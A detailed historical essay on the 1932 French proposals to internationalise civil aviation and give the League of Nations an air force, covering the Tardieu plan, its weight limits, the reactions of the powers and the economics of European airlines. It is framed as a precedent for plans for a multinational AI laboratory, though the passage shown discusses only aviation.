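# The 1932 proposals to internationalise civil aviation, compared with plans for a multinational AI laboratory

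## Air power, airlines and the League before 1932

In the early 1930s, proposals to internationalise civil aviation sought to transfer airliners from national control to the ownership or direction of an international body. France brought the idea to the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, as part of the Tardieu plan, which would also have given the League of Nations an air force. The motive was military, because a large airliner could carry bombs and a treaty that abolished bombers but left airlines alone might achieve very little. The debate is an early precedent for some current plans for a multinational AI laboratory, in which several states would jointly develop the most capable AI systems. Those plans are motivated by a similar worry about a civilian technology with military uses.

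### The League and the ban on German air power

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations in 1919 as a permanent association of states. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, bound members to accept "obligations not to resort to war" (preamble, in the United Nations' *The Covenant of the League of Nations*). Article 8 committed them to reduce national armaments to the lowest point consistent with national safety and the joint enforcement of international obligations. Under Article 16, if a member went to war in breach of the Covenant, the others had to break off trade and financial relations with it at once, but the League's Council could only recommend what forces each should contribute. A government that disarmed under Article 8 therefore had no assurance that other members would fight to defend it. This worried France more than most countries because it bordered Germany.

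Article 198 of the Treaty of Versailles stated that Germany's armed forces "must not include any military or naval air forces", and Article 202 obliged Germany to surrender its military aircraft and engines. The treaty did not forbid airlines, so the Allies had to decide which German aircraft were civil. Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves, a retired Royal Air Force officer and former British air representative at the League, described how they did this in a memorandum for the League of Nations' *Enquiries into the Economic, Administrative and Legal Situation of International Air Navigation* (1930). Allied air experts had advised in January 1919 that no rule could keep civil aircraft from military use without crippling air transport, but the Allied Supreme Council rejected the advice. Through 1919 and 1920 Allied inspectors confiscated aircraft as military while the defeated states protested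 that they were civil, until the Council ordered the experts to draw up a dividing line. The experts replied that this was impossible, but the Council insisted, and after months of argument they produced the "Nine Rules". According to Groves, the rules held back German civil aviation as well as military aviation, and the Allies eventually realised that the same tests would have classed most of their own civil aircraft as military.

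The Allies gave up most of these controls in 1926, as part of the settlement that brought Germany into the League. The notes to the US State Department's *Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)* date the agreement to 22 May, while the UK Parliament's *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926) records that Germany and five Allied states signed on 7 May. Germany confirmed that it would have no air force, and the Allies withdrew the committee that had policed the rules. The remaining restrictions were light. For six years from January 1926, no more than 36 members of the German army and navy could hold pilot's licences. Fifty police officers could also hold them, but the police could not own aircraft. Germany had to keep lists of its aircraft factories, engines, pilots and flying organisations at the League's disposal. The six-year period ended a month before the disarmament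 conference opened.

German commercial flying "made rapid strides after 1926", according to the notes in the US State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*. The ban had thus left Germany with no air force but one of the largest airline networks in Europe, which was awkward for its neighbours.

### The fear of a decisive air attack

German aircraft had bombed Britain during the war, and the British afterwards feared air attack more than anyone else. In *World police for world peace*, the historian Brett Holman (2010) traces the theory behind this fear, the "knock-out blow", to two British writers of 1916, but credits Groves with making it popular through a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922. According to the theory, bombers would attack cities at the start of a war, civilian morale would collapse, and the government would have to surrender within days or weeks, before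 armies had settled anything. Groves wrote that each side would strike "at the heart and nerve centres of its opponent", from dockyards and arsenals to the great cities, with thousands of bombers carrying explosives, incendiaries and poison gas.

This forecast was hard to test, since Groves also maintained that the raids of the First World War were no guide to the next war. Official figures did little to calm the public. Groves recalled in 1930 that the British Air Minister had stated four years earlier that one continental power could drop nearly 300 tons of bombs in the first 24 hours of a war. German aircraft had dropped about that much on England in the whole of the First World War.

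In 1922 Groves urged the British government to subsidise civil aviation in peacetime so that it could form the basis of a huge bomber fleet in wartime. He thought this would be cheaper than enlarging the Royal Air Force. Anyone who suspected foreign governments of subsidising their airlines for the same purpose could cite a British general who had recommended it in print.

### Airlines that lived on subsidy

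The airlines were tiny. Henri Bouché, a French aviation editor who wrote the economic part of the 1930 League of Nations enquiries, estimated that the aircraft of the seven leading countries flew about 66 million kilometres on regular lines in 1929, half of it by American aircraft. Twenty railway carriages a day could have carried all their passengers. The French companies had 133 pilots and about 360 aircraft. German lines had used roughly 200 aeroplanes the year before.

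Hardly any civil air transport covered its costs. Between 1919 and 1929 the governments of France, Germany, Britain and Italy together spent about 3,000 million francs (120 million dollars) on transport aviation, most of it in direct subsidies. Private capital came to about 300 million francs. In France the subsidy over ten years came to 51 francs for every ton carried one kilometre.

Hans Oppikofer, a law professor at Königsberg who contributed another of the enquiries, thought that governments subsidised airlines for reasons of commerce, national culture and armaments. On the military view, he wrote, a transport fleet was useless for defence by itself but a valuable complement to a country's fighting squadrons. He saw traces of this view in the laws of several states that required aircrew to be nationals, which he attributed partly to the wish for airmen whom the state could mobilise. In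 a dozen countries a ministry of war, defence or marine still ran civil aviation. But most countries, including Germany, had moved it to a civilian ministry during the 1920s. Nor does a subsidy alone prove that a government had bombers in mind, because airlines carried so few passengers that they would have needed subsidies whatever their purpose.

European governments already paid for their airlines and could imagine paying for them jointly, but the United States government had much less to pool and a much larger private industry to disrupt. Its reply in the League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932), which the disarmament conference gathered in its first months, listed 32 privately owned companies on domestic routes and 10,673 civil aeroplanes of all kinds. The federal government gave airlines no subsidies or loans, though it paid them more to carry air mail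 than the service earned. It also said that it did not even ask whether civil aircraft had features of military value.

### Early ideas of international control

The first proposals after the war were modest and concerned military aircraft. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative politician who had helped to create the League and then represented South Africa in its Assembly, suggested that members guarantee one another's defence. Each would earmark aeroplanes "to be ready to crush anyone who ventured on a sudden air attack". The aircraft would have stayed in their national air forces, under national officers. Groves, who had suggested something similar in 1920, called this the most promising idea that any League member had yet put forward.

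Two attempts to strengthen the League's guarantees, the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 and the Geneva Protocol of 1924, failed. Holman dates the growth of interest in a true international air force to the years that followed. In 1927 Philip Noel Baker, a professor of international relations in London, added to Cecil's scheme a network of skeleton bases where foreign squadrons could land to help a threatened state. The psychologist William McDougall went much further that year. He wanted states to disband their air forces altogether, so that nobody could resist a small international one based at a few well-chosen centres. David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal member of parliament, became the most persistent British champion of an international police force, but in his 1930 book he doubted that such a force could yet rely on aircraft alone.

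Earlier plans for a world police had assumed armies and navies, but these writers chose aircraft, partly because of how the British Empire had used them. Zaidi (2021), in *Controlling Scientific War*, points out that air power had seemed to control vast imperial territories cheaply and effectively. Internationalists came to see it as the one weapon that could let an international organisation enforce its law.

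The debate was slower to include airlines. On 24 December 1928 Henri de Jouvenel, a French senator and delegate to the League, urged France to propose at Geneva that states outlaw the aeroplane in war and make commercial aviation international. The Auckland Star's *Disarm in the Air* (1928) reports that a fellow senator replied, "What a splendid speech for our enemies abroad." De Jouvenel had combined the two measures that would dominate the air debates of 1932. In July 1931 a member of parliament asked whether the British government was studying the first of these, the abolition of military aviation by general agreement, and the junior air minister answered, "Certainly, a most intensive study" (Hansard, 1931).

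### The Preparatory Commission and the enquiries of 1930

The League set up a Preparatory Commission in 1925 to draft a disarmament treaty, and the question that the Allied experts had failed to settle in 1919 soon arose again. A subcommittee discussed it over three sessions in Geneva in 1926, and a large majority concluded that civil aircraft were readily convertible to war. The next year a committee of civil aviation experts, meeting in Brussels, came close to the opposite view. They held that if governments tried to separate civil and military aviation, civil aircraft would become more economical and "less and less useful for military purposes". The Preparatory Commission adopted the Brussels opinion in 1929.

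In his memorandum of 1930, Groves granted that small civil aeroplanes and modern fighters had diverged, but he called the Brussels opinion "totally unwarranted" for large airliners. The choice of policy depended on this disagreement, because rules about construction would be enough only if designers could make an airliner useless as a bomber. Groves proposed that each country's air strength should include its airliners as second-class bombers and their pilots as front-line airmen, and that states should then reduce their real bombers. His scheme left every airliner with its owner and did nothing to stop a government from using one as a bomber.

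The Brussels experts had also recommended that airlines of different countries make economic agreements with one another. This recommendation passed through the League's Assembly to its transport organisation, which commissioned the enquiries by Bouché, Groves, Oppikofer and an Italian official, and then called a committee of aviation administrators and lawyers to Geneva in July 1930. According to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the First Session* (1930), the committee's secretary acknowledged that national and sometimes military considerations had shaped the organisation of civil aviation, but said that the military problem itself was not for the committee to study. In the League of Nations' *Report on the First Session* (1930), the committee concluded that existing laws and political conditions made closer co-operation difficult. It recommended that governments and companies extend the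 "pools" through which airlines already worked together on international routes. It also noted that bolder plans faced a practical obstacle, because in most cases the law prevented one company from owning aircraft registered in different countries.

Bouché wanted each European country to pay part of its airline subsidies into a common fund, administered by a European aviation bank. The money would equip the main routes and in time, he thought, support an aircraft industry that was no longer a war industry. The committee agreed only to have the fund studied. Bouché considered the problem "neither technical nor economic, but purely political", and the League's division of labour partly supports his view. The officials who discussed joint airlines had to avoid the subject of bombers, which was left to disarmament experts who did not deal with the running of airlines.

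### What each scheme would have changed

Delegates in 1932 often used "control" for several different things, which the example of one aircraft can illustrate. Under the law of 1931, a three-engined Junkers that the German airline Luft Hansa flew between Berlin and Paris was on the German register, and the German state helped to pay for it. France could refuse to let the service cross its frontier, because each state was sovereign over its own airspace. If Germany went to war, the German government could take the aircraft and fit it with bombs.

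Under international supervision of civil aviation, Luft Hansa would keep the Junkers but be subject to inspection and rules. Inspectors might check the aircraft for bomb fittings, record its performance or examine the company's subsidies. This would give other governments some warning of a conversion to a bomber but would not prevent it, since the aircraft and crew would still be in Berlin and subject to German orders. Britain came to prefer supervision.

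Under internationalisation, an international body would own the Junkers, or at least decide where it flew and who flew it. A German government that wanted to use it as a bomber would have to seize it, which would be an open act against the other members. Seizure would still be physically possible whenever the aircraft was on a German aerodrome, so much would depend on where the body kept its fleet and whose nationals served in it.

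An international air force, under the League's command rather than any state's, need not affect the Junkers. The League would acquire its own bombers or fighters to use against an aggressor, and Luft Hansa could carry on as before. Holman treats an international air force and the internationalisation of civil aviation as distinct but usually linked ideas. They are linked because, if states scrapped their bombers or handed them to the League, the Junkers would become one of the most dangerous aircraft left in Germany, and its ownership would matter far more.

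### The conference and its draft

The conference opened on 2 February 1932, chaired by Arthur Henderson, who had been British Foreign Secretary until the previous summer. Some sixty states took part, including the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which belonged to the League, and Germany, which demanded equality of rights, meaning the same arms rules as everyone else. The delegates started with a draft convention that the Preparatory Commission had finished in December 1930. It listed the kinds of armaments that states would limit and left the figures blank for the conference to fill in. It proposed ceilings on the number and total horsepower of military aircraft. It followed the Brussels view that governments should keep civil and military aviation separate, and would have left every airliner under its national flag. Three days after the opening, the French delegation tabled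 a plan to internationalise civil aviation.

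## The Tardieu plan of February 1932

André Tardieu, the French War Minister, circulated the plan on Friday 5 February, before the general debate began. It "came as a complete surprise", according to the Evening Post's *Armed Disarmament* (1932). The United Press Association's *Disarmament*, a press cable of the same weekend, credited Tardieu with forestalling Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, whose speech was to have launched the conference. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reported that Tardieu in effect wanted delegates to scrap their draft convention. The plan itself, tabled as Conf. D. 56 (French Delegation, 1932), was worded more tactfully and took the draft as the basis for action. But under the draft, governments would have bargained over how many weapons each could keep, whereas Tardieu wanted them to decide who would command the most powerful ones.

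The plan had five chapters. The first dealt with airliners and bombers, and the second applied a similar arrangement to heavy artillery, large warships and large submarines. The third proposed an international police force. The fourth contained rules to protect civilians from bombardment, and the fifth listed political conditions that the French considered necessary for the rest to work.

### The limit on civil aircraft

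The French plan classified civil aircraft by unladen (empty) weight. The conference would set a limit, and each government would forbid its nationals to build or fly anything heavier. This was meant to keep aircraft "capable of military use" out of national hands. The plan used weight as a proxy for that capability, presumably because a heavy aircraft can usually carry a large load a long way. Seaplanes would have a separate weight limit, and airships a volume limit.

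Only an international air transport service under the League's auspices could use aircraft above x. Continental, intercontinental and intercolonial organisations would run the routes. The service would divide its orders for new aircraft among national aircraft industries according to their capacity. A German factory could therefore keep building large airliners even though no German company could fly them. This probably made the scheme easier for manufacturers to accept, but it also left countries with the skills and workshops needed to build large bombers.

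France made an exception for colonial routes. A state could open a line to colonial territories in which it had a particular interest, provided it paid for the line if the League asked. The League would also have to approve the number, type and weight of the aircraft. It is unclear whether aircraft on these lines would have belonged to the international service, and so whether the League could have taken them over in a crisis.

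The League would have an "exclusive, permanent and inalienable right" to requisition the service's own aircraft. The word "exclusive" mattered most, because a government at war would normally expect to take over its airlines, and every government would give up that power. Governments would also promise not to embargo or seize the service's aircraft, and to help the League collect them. The plan did not specify whether the League would use requisitioned airliners to carry troops or drop bombs, or what would happen if a government that had decided on war broke its promise and kept the airliners on its aerodromes. France later gave the conference's Air Commission a study of how to organise the international airlines (League of Nations, 1932), but offered it as "only a basis of discussion".

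Tardieu made all this the "necessary condition" of his military proposals, since large airliners left in national hands could have replaced the bombers.

### The limits on military aircraft

For military aircraft, France proposed two limits, z and a higher one, y. A state could keep aircraft below z under its own command in all circumstances. It could have aircraft between z and y only if it promised to place them at the League's disposal when members took common action under Article 16, and the League would keep them under permanent inspection. It could neither keep nor build aircraft above y. States that already owned aircraft above y when the convention came into force would transfer them to the League, which would decide where to station them and organise the command of an international air force.

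The middle category closely resembled Cecil's scheme of 1922. The top category went much further, because states would lose the aircraft altogether. Yet the plan did not specify who would fly the League's bombers, who would pay for them, or who would build new ones when the transferred machines wore out. These were serious omissions, since France wanted the League to have "a superiority in air strength". If French crews went on flying the same bombers from French aerodromes, a French government could easily have taken them back, and the promise not to seize aircraft covered only the airliners.

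### Sorting real aircraft

France left all these limits blank. The League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), the official volume of conference documents, prints the plan with an explanatory table and a note that the conference would determine the limits. To show how much depended on them, the table below sorts five aircraft of about 1932 using invented values of 3 tons for x, 4 tons for y and 2 tons for z. The aircraft weights are approximate and varied between versions of each type.

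| Aircraft | Use | Unladen weight | Result under the invented limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Havilland Gipsy Moth | Private light aeroplane | 0.4 tons | Below x: the owner keeps it |
| Handley Page H.P.42 | British airliner | 8 tons | Above x: only the international service may fly it |
| Hawker Hart | British light bomber | 1.1 tons | Below z: Britain keeps it freely |
| Lioré et Olivier LeO 20 | French night bomber | 2.7 tons | Between z and y: France keeps it only if it pledges it to the League |
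| Vickers Virginia | British night bomber | 4.4 tons | Above y: Britain hands it to the League |

Small changes in the limits would have affected whether a country could keep a whole fleet, and on what terms. With z at 3 tons instead of 2, France could have kept the LeO 20 without any pledge. With y at 5 tons, Britain could have kept its Virginias by pledging them. Any value of y between 2.7 and 4.4 tons would have taken the Virginias from Britain and left the LeO 20 with France. Experts from each country would have advised on the figures, knowing which of their own country's aircraft were close to a limit.

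The example also shows a weakness in using weight as the test. The Hart was designed as a bomber, but it would have escaped every restriction because it was small. Exempting light aircraft was partly deliberate, since France was chiefly concerned with aircraft that could carry heavy loads far into enemy territory. But a light bomber based near a frontier could still have reached a city on the other side.

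The conference would also have had to coordinate the civil limit, x, with the military limit, z. With x at 3 tons and z at 2, an airline could have flown a 2.5-ton aircraft without any League involvement, while an air force could have kept one of the same weight only under pledge and inspection. A government that wanted to avoid the pledge could have encouraged its airlines to buy aircraft weighing between 2 and 3 tons. To prevent this, the conference would have had to set x no higher than z, which would have brought more airliners under the League.

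### Troops, ships and political conditions

France also wanted states to contribute to an international police force that the League could use before a war began. The force would be permanently available and free to cross frontiers. It would occupy areas where war threatened and support the League's commissioners there. France offered it a mixed brigade, a light naval division and a group of reconnaissance and fighter aircraft. The League would arrange the command and could inspect the contingents.

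If prevention failed, states would send the victim a "first contingent" whose size would depend on where the war was. For a war outside Europe, France offered another mixed brigade, another light naval division, a mixed group of aircraft, and munitions and equipment without the men to operate it. For a war in Europe, it offered a full division, a naval division, aircraft, and munitions and equipment with crews. If the aggressor bordered on France, France would add forces by agreement with the League in each case.

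Under all these offers, no state would have to send anything until the forces at the League's disposal reached a minimum total, which France again left blank, and the principal states were contributing in fair proportion to one another. The second condition protected France from having to act alone, but it also meant that if one great power refused to take part, the others could argue that they had no obligation to contribute.

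The political conditions were harder still to meet. They included an agreed definition of the aggressor and compulsory arbitration, which would oblige states to submit their disputes to a binding decision. France also wanted international control over how arms agreements were carried out, and guarantees that whoever controlled the international force would decide quickly and in line with international law. The delegation thought the rest of the plan "ineffective and even unthinkable" without such measures, but it made no concrete proposals for them, reserving the right to do so later. Tardieu was therefore making disarmament depend on a settlement that the League's members had sought for a decade without success.

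### Who would decide that an attack had happened

The fourth chapter prohibited incendiary, gas and bacterial projectiles. It also prohibited bombardment by aircraft or artillery beyond a certain distance from the front line, except against air bases and the positions of long-range guns. The plan also left this distance blank. Similar restrictions applied along coasts. A flagrant violation would count as prima facie evidence that the guilty state had resorted to war under Article 16. France thought that governments could adopt these rules unconditionally, whatever happened to the rest of the plan.

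The first two chapters refer several times to these rules as those of "Chapter V", but the printed fifth chapter contains only the political conditions. The League's official volume has the same mismatch. The drafters probably changed the numbering late and overlooked the cross-references.

A state bombed from the air in breach of the rules could immediately use all its air forces, including the aircraft it had pledged to the League. It only had to notify the League. It would also be released from its obligations towards the aggressor. The French argued that a country under air attack could not be left without its full strength, which was reasonable given the fear of a knock-out blow. Few governments would have pledged their aircraft if they had needed permission to use them in self-defence.

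But the clause let a state decide for itself whether it had been bombed. A government could falsely announce that its neighbour had bombed one of its towns, notify the League and, in practice, use its pledged aircraft at once without waiting for a reply. It could also claim to be free of its obligations towards the neighbour, apparently including the bombing rules themselves. A parallel clause in the second chapter would also have released pledged battleships, large submarines and heavy artillery, and its wording did not limit the release to the state under attack.

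A false claim would not entitle the government to the League's own bombers or the international airliners. It would also breach the convention, because the clause covers only a state that has really suffered a bombardment. But the League would discover that the claim was false only after an investigation, and by then the government's aircraft could have bombed the neighbour. The neighbour would then have a genuine right to release all its own forces, and the League would have notifications from two states at war, each blaming the other.

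Governments could also disagree in good faith about how the rules applied. The rules allowed attacks on air bases, so a state whose bombs hit a suburb beside an aerodrome could say it had aimed at the aerodrome. The rules also limited bombing by distance from the front line, which might not exist on the first night of a war, when the danger of a surprise attack was greatest.

The League would have needed longer to act than the victim, because some authority had to decide who the aggressor was before the League could use its air force or call on other states' pledged aircraft. The plan did not name that authority or explain how it would vote, and under the Covenant the Council could only recommend military action. In a war between two well-armed members, both would probably have taken back their pledged aircraft within hours. The League would then have had to rely on its own bombers, whatever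 airliners it could collect and the aircraft of countries that were not yet fighting. Whether that gave it superiority would have depended on the figures for y and x, which the plan left blank.

### First reactions

Most critics complained that the plan contained no disarmament. German delegates called it "a beautiful fable lacking a moral", as Time reported, and the Italians joked that Tardieu, facing 57 armed states, had proposed to create a 58th. According to the United Press Association, the Italians regarded the scheme as a mere transfer of armaments and disliked making the League a dominant power. Cecil's criticism was telling because he had himself proposed that states earmark aircraft for common defence. He was at Geneva for the League's voluntary supporters, not for the British government, and he welcomed the proposals but thought that they began "at the wrong end". He wanted to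 know first whether France would give up the weapons that the peace treaties had forbidden to the defeated countries.

The complaint was fair but incomplete. Aircraft heavier than y would have been transferred, not scrapped, and the first chapter did not limit the number of aircraft lighter than z. But a low y would have deprived national governments of their heaviest bombers, which the draft convention would not have done.

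Germany had a further grievance. T. R. Davies's *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (2004) lists the permanent continuation of the Versailles restrictions among the aims of French policy at this stage. On those terms, Germany would have gained nothing from z and y and lost its large airliners to the international service, while France would have kept every military aircraft below z. On 18 February Germany proposed instead that all states abolish their air forces, as it had been obliged to do.

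British critics worried more about the League's new powers. *Disarmament*, a leading article in The Spectator in February 1932, objected that France wanted "to arm a new super-state", although the League's founders had carefully avoided creating one. It doubted that states would obey bombing rules once their troops were desperate. It also noted that even David Davies expected the authority in charge of a world police to move slowly, and that the French had made no provision for this. These were strong points, but the article was less convincing when it argued that Britain could not rely on an international force against a sudden attack on the North-West Frontier of India. The plan would have left Britain its own army and most of its lighter aircraft for that purpose.

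Simon replied in his own speech by proposing to abolish poison gas and submarines. According to Time, he looked at the French delegates and added that nobody still believed in securing peace "by preparing for war". Davies writes that the British government otherwise "simply ignored" the plan. It had little room to do anything else, because in December 1931 the cabinet had decided against any European guarantees beyond those of the 1925 Locarno treaties, under which Britain had undertaken to uphold the frontier between France and Germany.

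The United States and the Soviet Union, the two great powers outside the League, were even less likely to agree. Time took it as certain that the United States would never place its forces at the League's disposal. France had foreseen part of this difficulty, and a footnote to its plan allowed for a separate international authority if non-members joined. The American magazine also remarked that France was proposing just what Soviet propagandists accused the capitalist powers of plotting, a combined force that could crush communism in Russia. The Soviet delegation responded with a rival programme, asking the conference on 18 February to base its work on general and complete disarmament.

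Several countries supported the plan in speeches that appear in the League of Nations volume. Romania gave it "its warmest welcome and its fullest support". Poland expressed "real satisfaction" that the League might acquire executive power. Finland and Latvia also favoured the plan, and Finland was prepared to entrust some duties to a body wider than the League if disarmament required it. Belgium was more cautious. It spoke of banning bombing aircraft and, as a corollary, internationalising civil aviation, but expected security to come only by stages. Canada, which was far from any likely aggressor, preferred conciliation to sanctions and did not want the League to become a super-state.

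The warmest support came from smaller countries that bordered Germany or the Soviet Union and could expect help. Britain, Italy and the United States, which would have had to supply much of the force, were sceptical or indifferent. Their attitude was decisive because France required the principal states to contribute in fair proportion.

### Whether France meant it

The Spectator reluctantly wondered whether the French had given the conference something to talk about so that they could attend to their own affairs at home. French archives partly support this suspicion. Davies quotes a note to the Prime Minister, dated 6 January 1932, from Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan. Aubert called the plan's central idea, common action against aggressors, "unreal". He considered the proposal real only "as a tactic", because he saw the conference as a theatrical contest in which governments used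 simple ideas to win over world opinion. Davies accepts that the plan's designers did not intend to disarm.

The terms of the plan are consistent with this, since none of the undertakings would take effect until all the contracting parties had ratified the convention. France therefore risked very little by proposing them. In July 1931 it had declared that its armaments were already as low as its security allowed. The Spectator's *M. Tardieu Stiffens* (1932) reported in March that Tardieu, by then Prime Minister, had tied any French reduction to the plan and ruled out any increase in German armaments. This condition suited a government that did not want to reduce its armaments, because other powers were unlikely to accept the plan.

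Aubert's note shows that he doubted states would act together, but it does not prove that the French were indifferent to what they proposed. France had good reason for such doubts. In 1919 Britain and the United States promised to help France against an unprovoked German attack, but the American Senate did not ratify the treaty and Britain then withdrew its promise. French intelligence also knew that Germany was training military pilots in the Soviet Union in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. An official could expect other governments to reject the plan and still want the protection it would have given. The remarks that Davies quotes concern common action against aggressors and do not reveal what Aubert thought of international airlines.

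Davies argues that France eventually conceded more than any other power at the conference. In November 1932 a new French plan asked Britain and the United States for little more than consultation. By September 1933 France was ready to accept a British draft that required it to destroy its heavy weapons and cut its army to 200,000 men, provided that international supervision first passed a four-year trial. By then it had given up its demand for new guarantees from Britain and the United States, its insistence on transferring weapons to the League, and its refusal to recognise German equality.

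However, Tardieu did not make these concessions. A centre-left coalition replaced his government in June 1932, and he attacked its November plan in the newspaper *L'Echo de Paris* for abandoning the essential features of his own. The concessions show that French policy could change with the government, but they are weak evidence of what Tardieu intended in February. He may well have been willing to carry out his plan if every other power had accepted it, since France would then have obtained the guarantees it had wanted since 1919. Aubert's note suggests that at least one of the plan's designers never expected the other powers to accept it.

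## The French scheme for international airlines

In February France had said little about how its international air service would work. On 14 April 1932 it gave the conference's Air Commission some of the missing details in a paper that became the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), or Conf. D. 115. The French delegation claimed that no other measure could keep airliners out of war without holding back technical progress. A treaty capping the size of each country's airline fleet would have stopped airlines from growing, while the French scheme let them grow as fast as traffic allowed. Because its neighbour would not own an airline, a government would no longer need a larger air force to keep up with the neighbour's fleet of airliners.

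The paper dealt only with air transport. France still relied on its weight limits to restrain the aircraft that remained under national control, though it now admitted that these limits might not be enough and also suggested limiting engine power.

### The Unions and their companies

International Air Transport Unions would be the only bodies allowed to own large transport aircraft. They would certify aircraft, license crews, study new models, share out aircraft orders, and decide which routes to open or close. International operating companies would fly the routes under concessions from the Unions, which could keep the aircraft or transfer ownership to the companies.

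France preferred one Union for the whole world but accepted that there might be several, provided that each covered all the countries in a large part of the globe and that all of Europe belonged to the same one. The delegation wanted broad membership to keep each Union impartial. A Union that included France and Poland but left out Germany would have looked much like a military alliance.

Each Union would have an Assembly, with representatives from every member state, to make the final decision on routes. A Council would study proposed routes, negotiate timetables directly with the governments concerned and grant the concessions. Representatives of every country on an international route would join the Council when it drew up the proposal for that line, but France did not specify who the Council's regular members would be. A Managing Committee would carry out decisions and supervise the companies.

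The companies would choose their directors and pilots from the member states in "an equitable proportion to be determined". Mechanics and other ground staff could be nationals of the country where they lived. There were few pilots' posts to share. *Economics of Air Transport in Europe* (Bouché, 1935) counted about 450 airline pilots on the European network in 1932, of whom 103 flew for Luft Hansa and 96 for French companies.

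### Paying for the fleet and building it

Each government would buy the large airliners from their owners, by whatever procedure it chose, and hand them to the Union. The value of the aircraft would count towards the state's entrance payment. A state that owed 10 million francs and contributed aircraft worth 12 million could get 2 million back, while a state without airliners would pay in cash.

France did not explain who would value the aircraft, so a government could have used the entrance payment to get rid of its obsolete aircraft at a good price. Bouché found that airlines kept many aircraft on their books that hardly flew. French companies listed 181 aircraft on the European network in 1932, but he was certain that their successor, Air France, was using no more than 100 of them a year later.

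After that, annual subsidies from the member states would pay for administration, routes and new aircraft. The operating companies would choose the models, and the Union would share out the orders among the member states, as France had proposed in February. It would also share out heavy repairs. France now suggested that each state's share might depend on its financial contribution. If a country declined its share of the work, the others would divide it.

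The table below, calculated from Bouché's figures, shows what that basis might have meant if states had kept paying what they already spent on their airlines. The second column counts aircraft by the national industry that supplied or licensed them.

| Country | Share of European airline subsidies, 1932 | Share of the European airline fleet, January 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 30% | 27% |
| Italy | 23% | 6% |
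| Germany (without the German-Soviet airline Deruluft) | 21% | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 4% |
| Netherlands | 2% | 23% |

Allocating aircraft orders in proportion to subsidies would have suited France and ruined the Dutch. Fokker, the Dutch manufacturer, had designed nearly half of Europe's airliners with three or four engines, while Italian factories had concentrated on military aircraft. The French scheme partly addressed this problem by allowing the Unions to buy licences, so an Italian factory could have built Fokkers. That would have given the airlines good aircraft and Italy the work, but also taught Italian factories to build large aeroplanes.

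### A colonial route: Rome to Tripoli

In February it had been unclear whether aircraft on colonial routes would belong to the international service. France now proposed that the Union should open such routes at a state's request and that international companies should fly them. One example of a colonial route was the Italian service from Rome to Tripoli, then the capital of an Italian colony. It covered 1,225 kilometres via Syracuse and Malta, and ran daily for three months of the year and three times a week for the rest.

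Italy would have applied to the Union, and the Council would then have considered whether the line earned enough for the Union to bear its costs. According to Bouché, customers paid about 719,000 francs on this route in 1932 and the Italian government paid about 9,354,000, so customers provided 7% of the revenue. The Council would almost certainly have refused to bear such a loss. It could still have granted a concession to an international company, but Italy would have had to cover the operating deficit. On the 1932 figures, that would have been more than nine million francs a year, on top of Italy's ordinary subsidy to the Union.

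Italy was already paying this money, but under the French scheme it would no longer have controlled the aircraft. The League could have requisitioned them, and their pilots would have come from several countries. France insisted that colonial lines must never allow a country to rebuild an air fleet fit for war.

The Council's test was the difficulty, because France did not specify how much a line had to earn. It cannot have meant that a line must break even, since hardly any would have passed. Customers provided about a quarter of the revenue of Europe's subsidised airlines in 1932. Bouché estimated that even between Paris and London, by far the busiest route, the British company Imperial Airways earned only 76% of its revenue from customers.

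Every applicant would also have had a reason to call its colonial line international, since all the members shared the losses on international lines. Italy had a fair case for its Tripoli route, which stopped at Malta, a British colony, and which League officials appear to have included in their plan for a main European network. The other members could have replied that few people except Italians needed to fly to Tripoli.

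### The economic case and the League's studies

France also argued that joint airlines would save money by ending needless competition and duplicate services, and so let governments cut their subsidies. It cited the work of the League's Air Transport Co-operation Committee, whose administrators and lawyers had recommended airline pools in 1930. In November 1931 one of the committee's subcommittees had asked Bouché to study how a main network of permanent European routes could operate, and what it would cost if services no longer overlapped.

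The disarmament conference interrupted this work. The subcommittee met in Geneva on 6 and 7 May 1932 and had to give its opinion before Bouché had reported. A few days later the full committee endorsed a provisional map and recommended faster, more frequent, year-round services. It also recommended "co-operation between national companies" as the best way to run international routes. This last recommendation seemed to reject the French scheme, which France had presented less than a month earlier.

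Bouché later explained that the last recommendation was his own mistake. One member had expressed this view in a written reply, Bouché had included it in a summary of opinions, and it had passed into the final report without discussion. When members did discuss the choice between partial pools, complete pools and an international company, they could not agree. The recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the League's experts opposed international airlines.

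Bouché's investigation took until February 1935. The airlines' trade association would not describe its members' pooling agreements, and governments took most of 1933 to answer his questions. Some governments treated their figures as confidential, which is why many of his totals are estimates.

His results largely supported the French diagnosis. In 1932 European airlines received about 135 million francs from customers and 420 million in direct subsidies, and he estimated that states spent at least another 150 million on their behalf. He wrote that national networks "exist side by side and often overlap". The companies used 79 types of aircraft and 53 types of engine. Luft Hansa flew 1,130,000 kilometres in August and 130,000 in January. American airlines had 580 aircraft to Europe's 623 but flew almost three times as far.

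He also calculated how much a better-organised fleet could carry. Europe's airliners could together lift about 500 tons. If they flew four hours a day at 170 kilometres an hour, they would offer 124 million ton-kilometres a year (a ton-kilometre is one ton carried one kilometre). With slightly under half the space filled, the existing rate, they would carry nearly 60 million. They actually carried about 12.5 million, so less than a quarter of the fleet could have done the work.

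Bouché recognised that this calculation was theoretical, because it assumed that somebody could move the aircraft to wherever traffic needed them. He asked what country would close its weak routes and keep paying the same subsidies into a general pool that might give it little in return. France was asking governments to do more or less that. Its promise to share out aircraft orders would have reduced the savings further, since the Unions could not always have bought from the cheapest factory.

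The American figures also do not show that joint ownership was the remedy. The American companies were private and flew over one large country without frontiers. In Europe, the Dutch national airline KLM faced severe competition, yet it raised the share of its revenue paid by customers from 59% to 76% in a single year. Bouché attributed this mainly to KLM's small network and the position of the Netherlands on the main trade routes, along with good aircraft purchases.

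Much of the waste came from the choice of routes. In 1933 Italy paid 50 francs in subsidy for every ton-kilometre its airlines carried, while the Netherlands paid three. A Union that kept the Italian routes would have inherited most of their losses. Closing those routes would have saved a great deal of money but left Italy with little reason to join.

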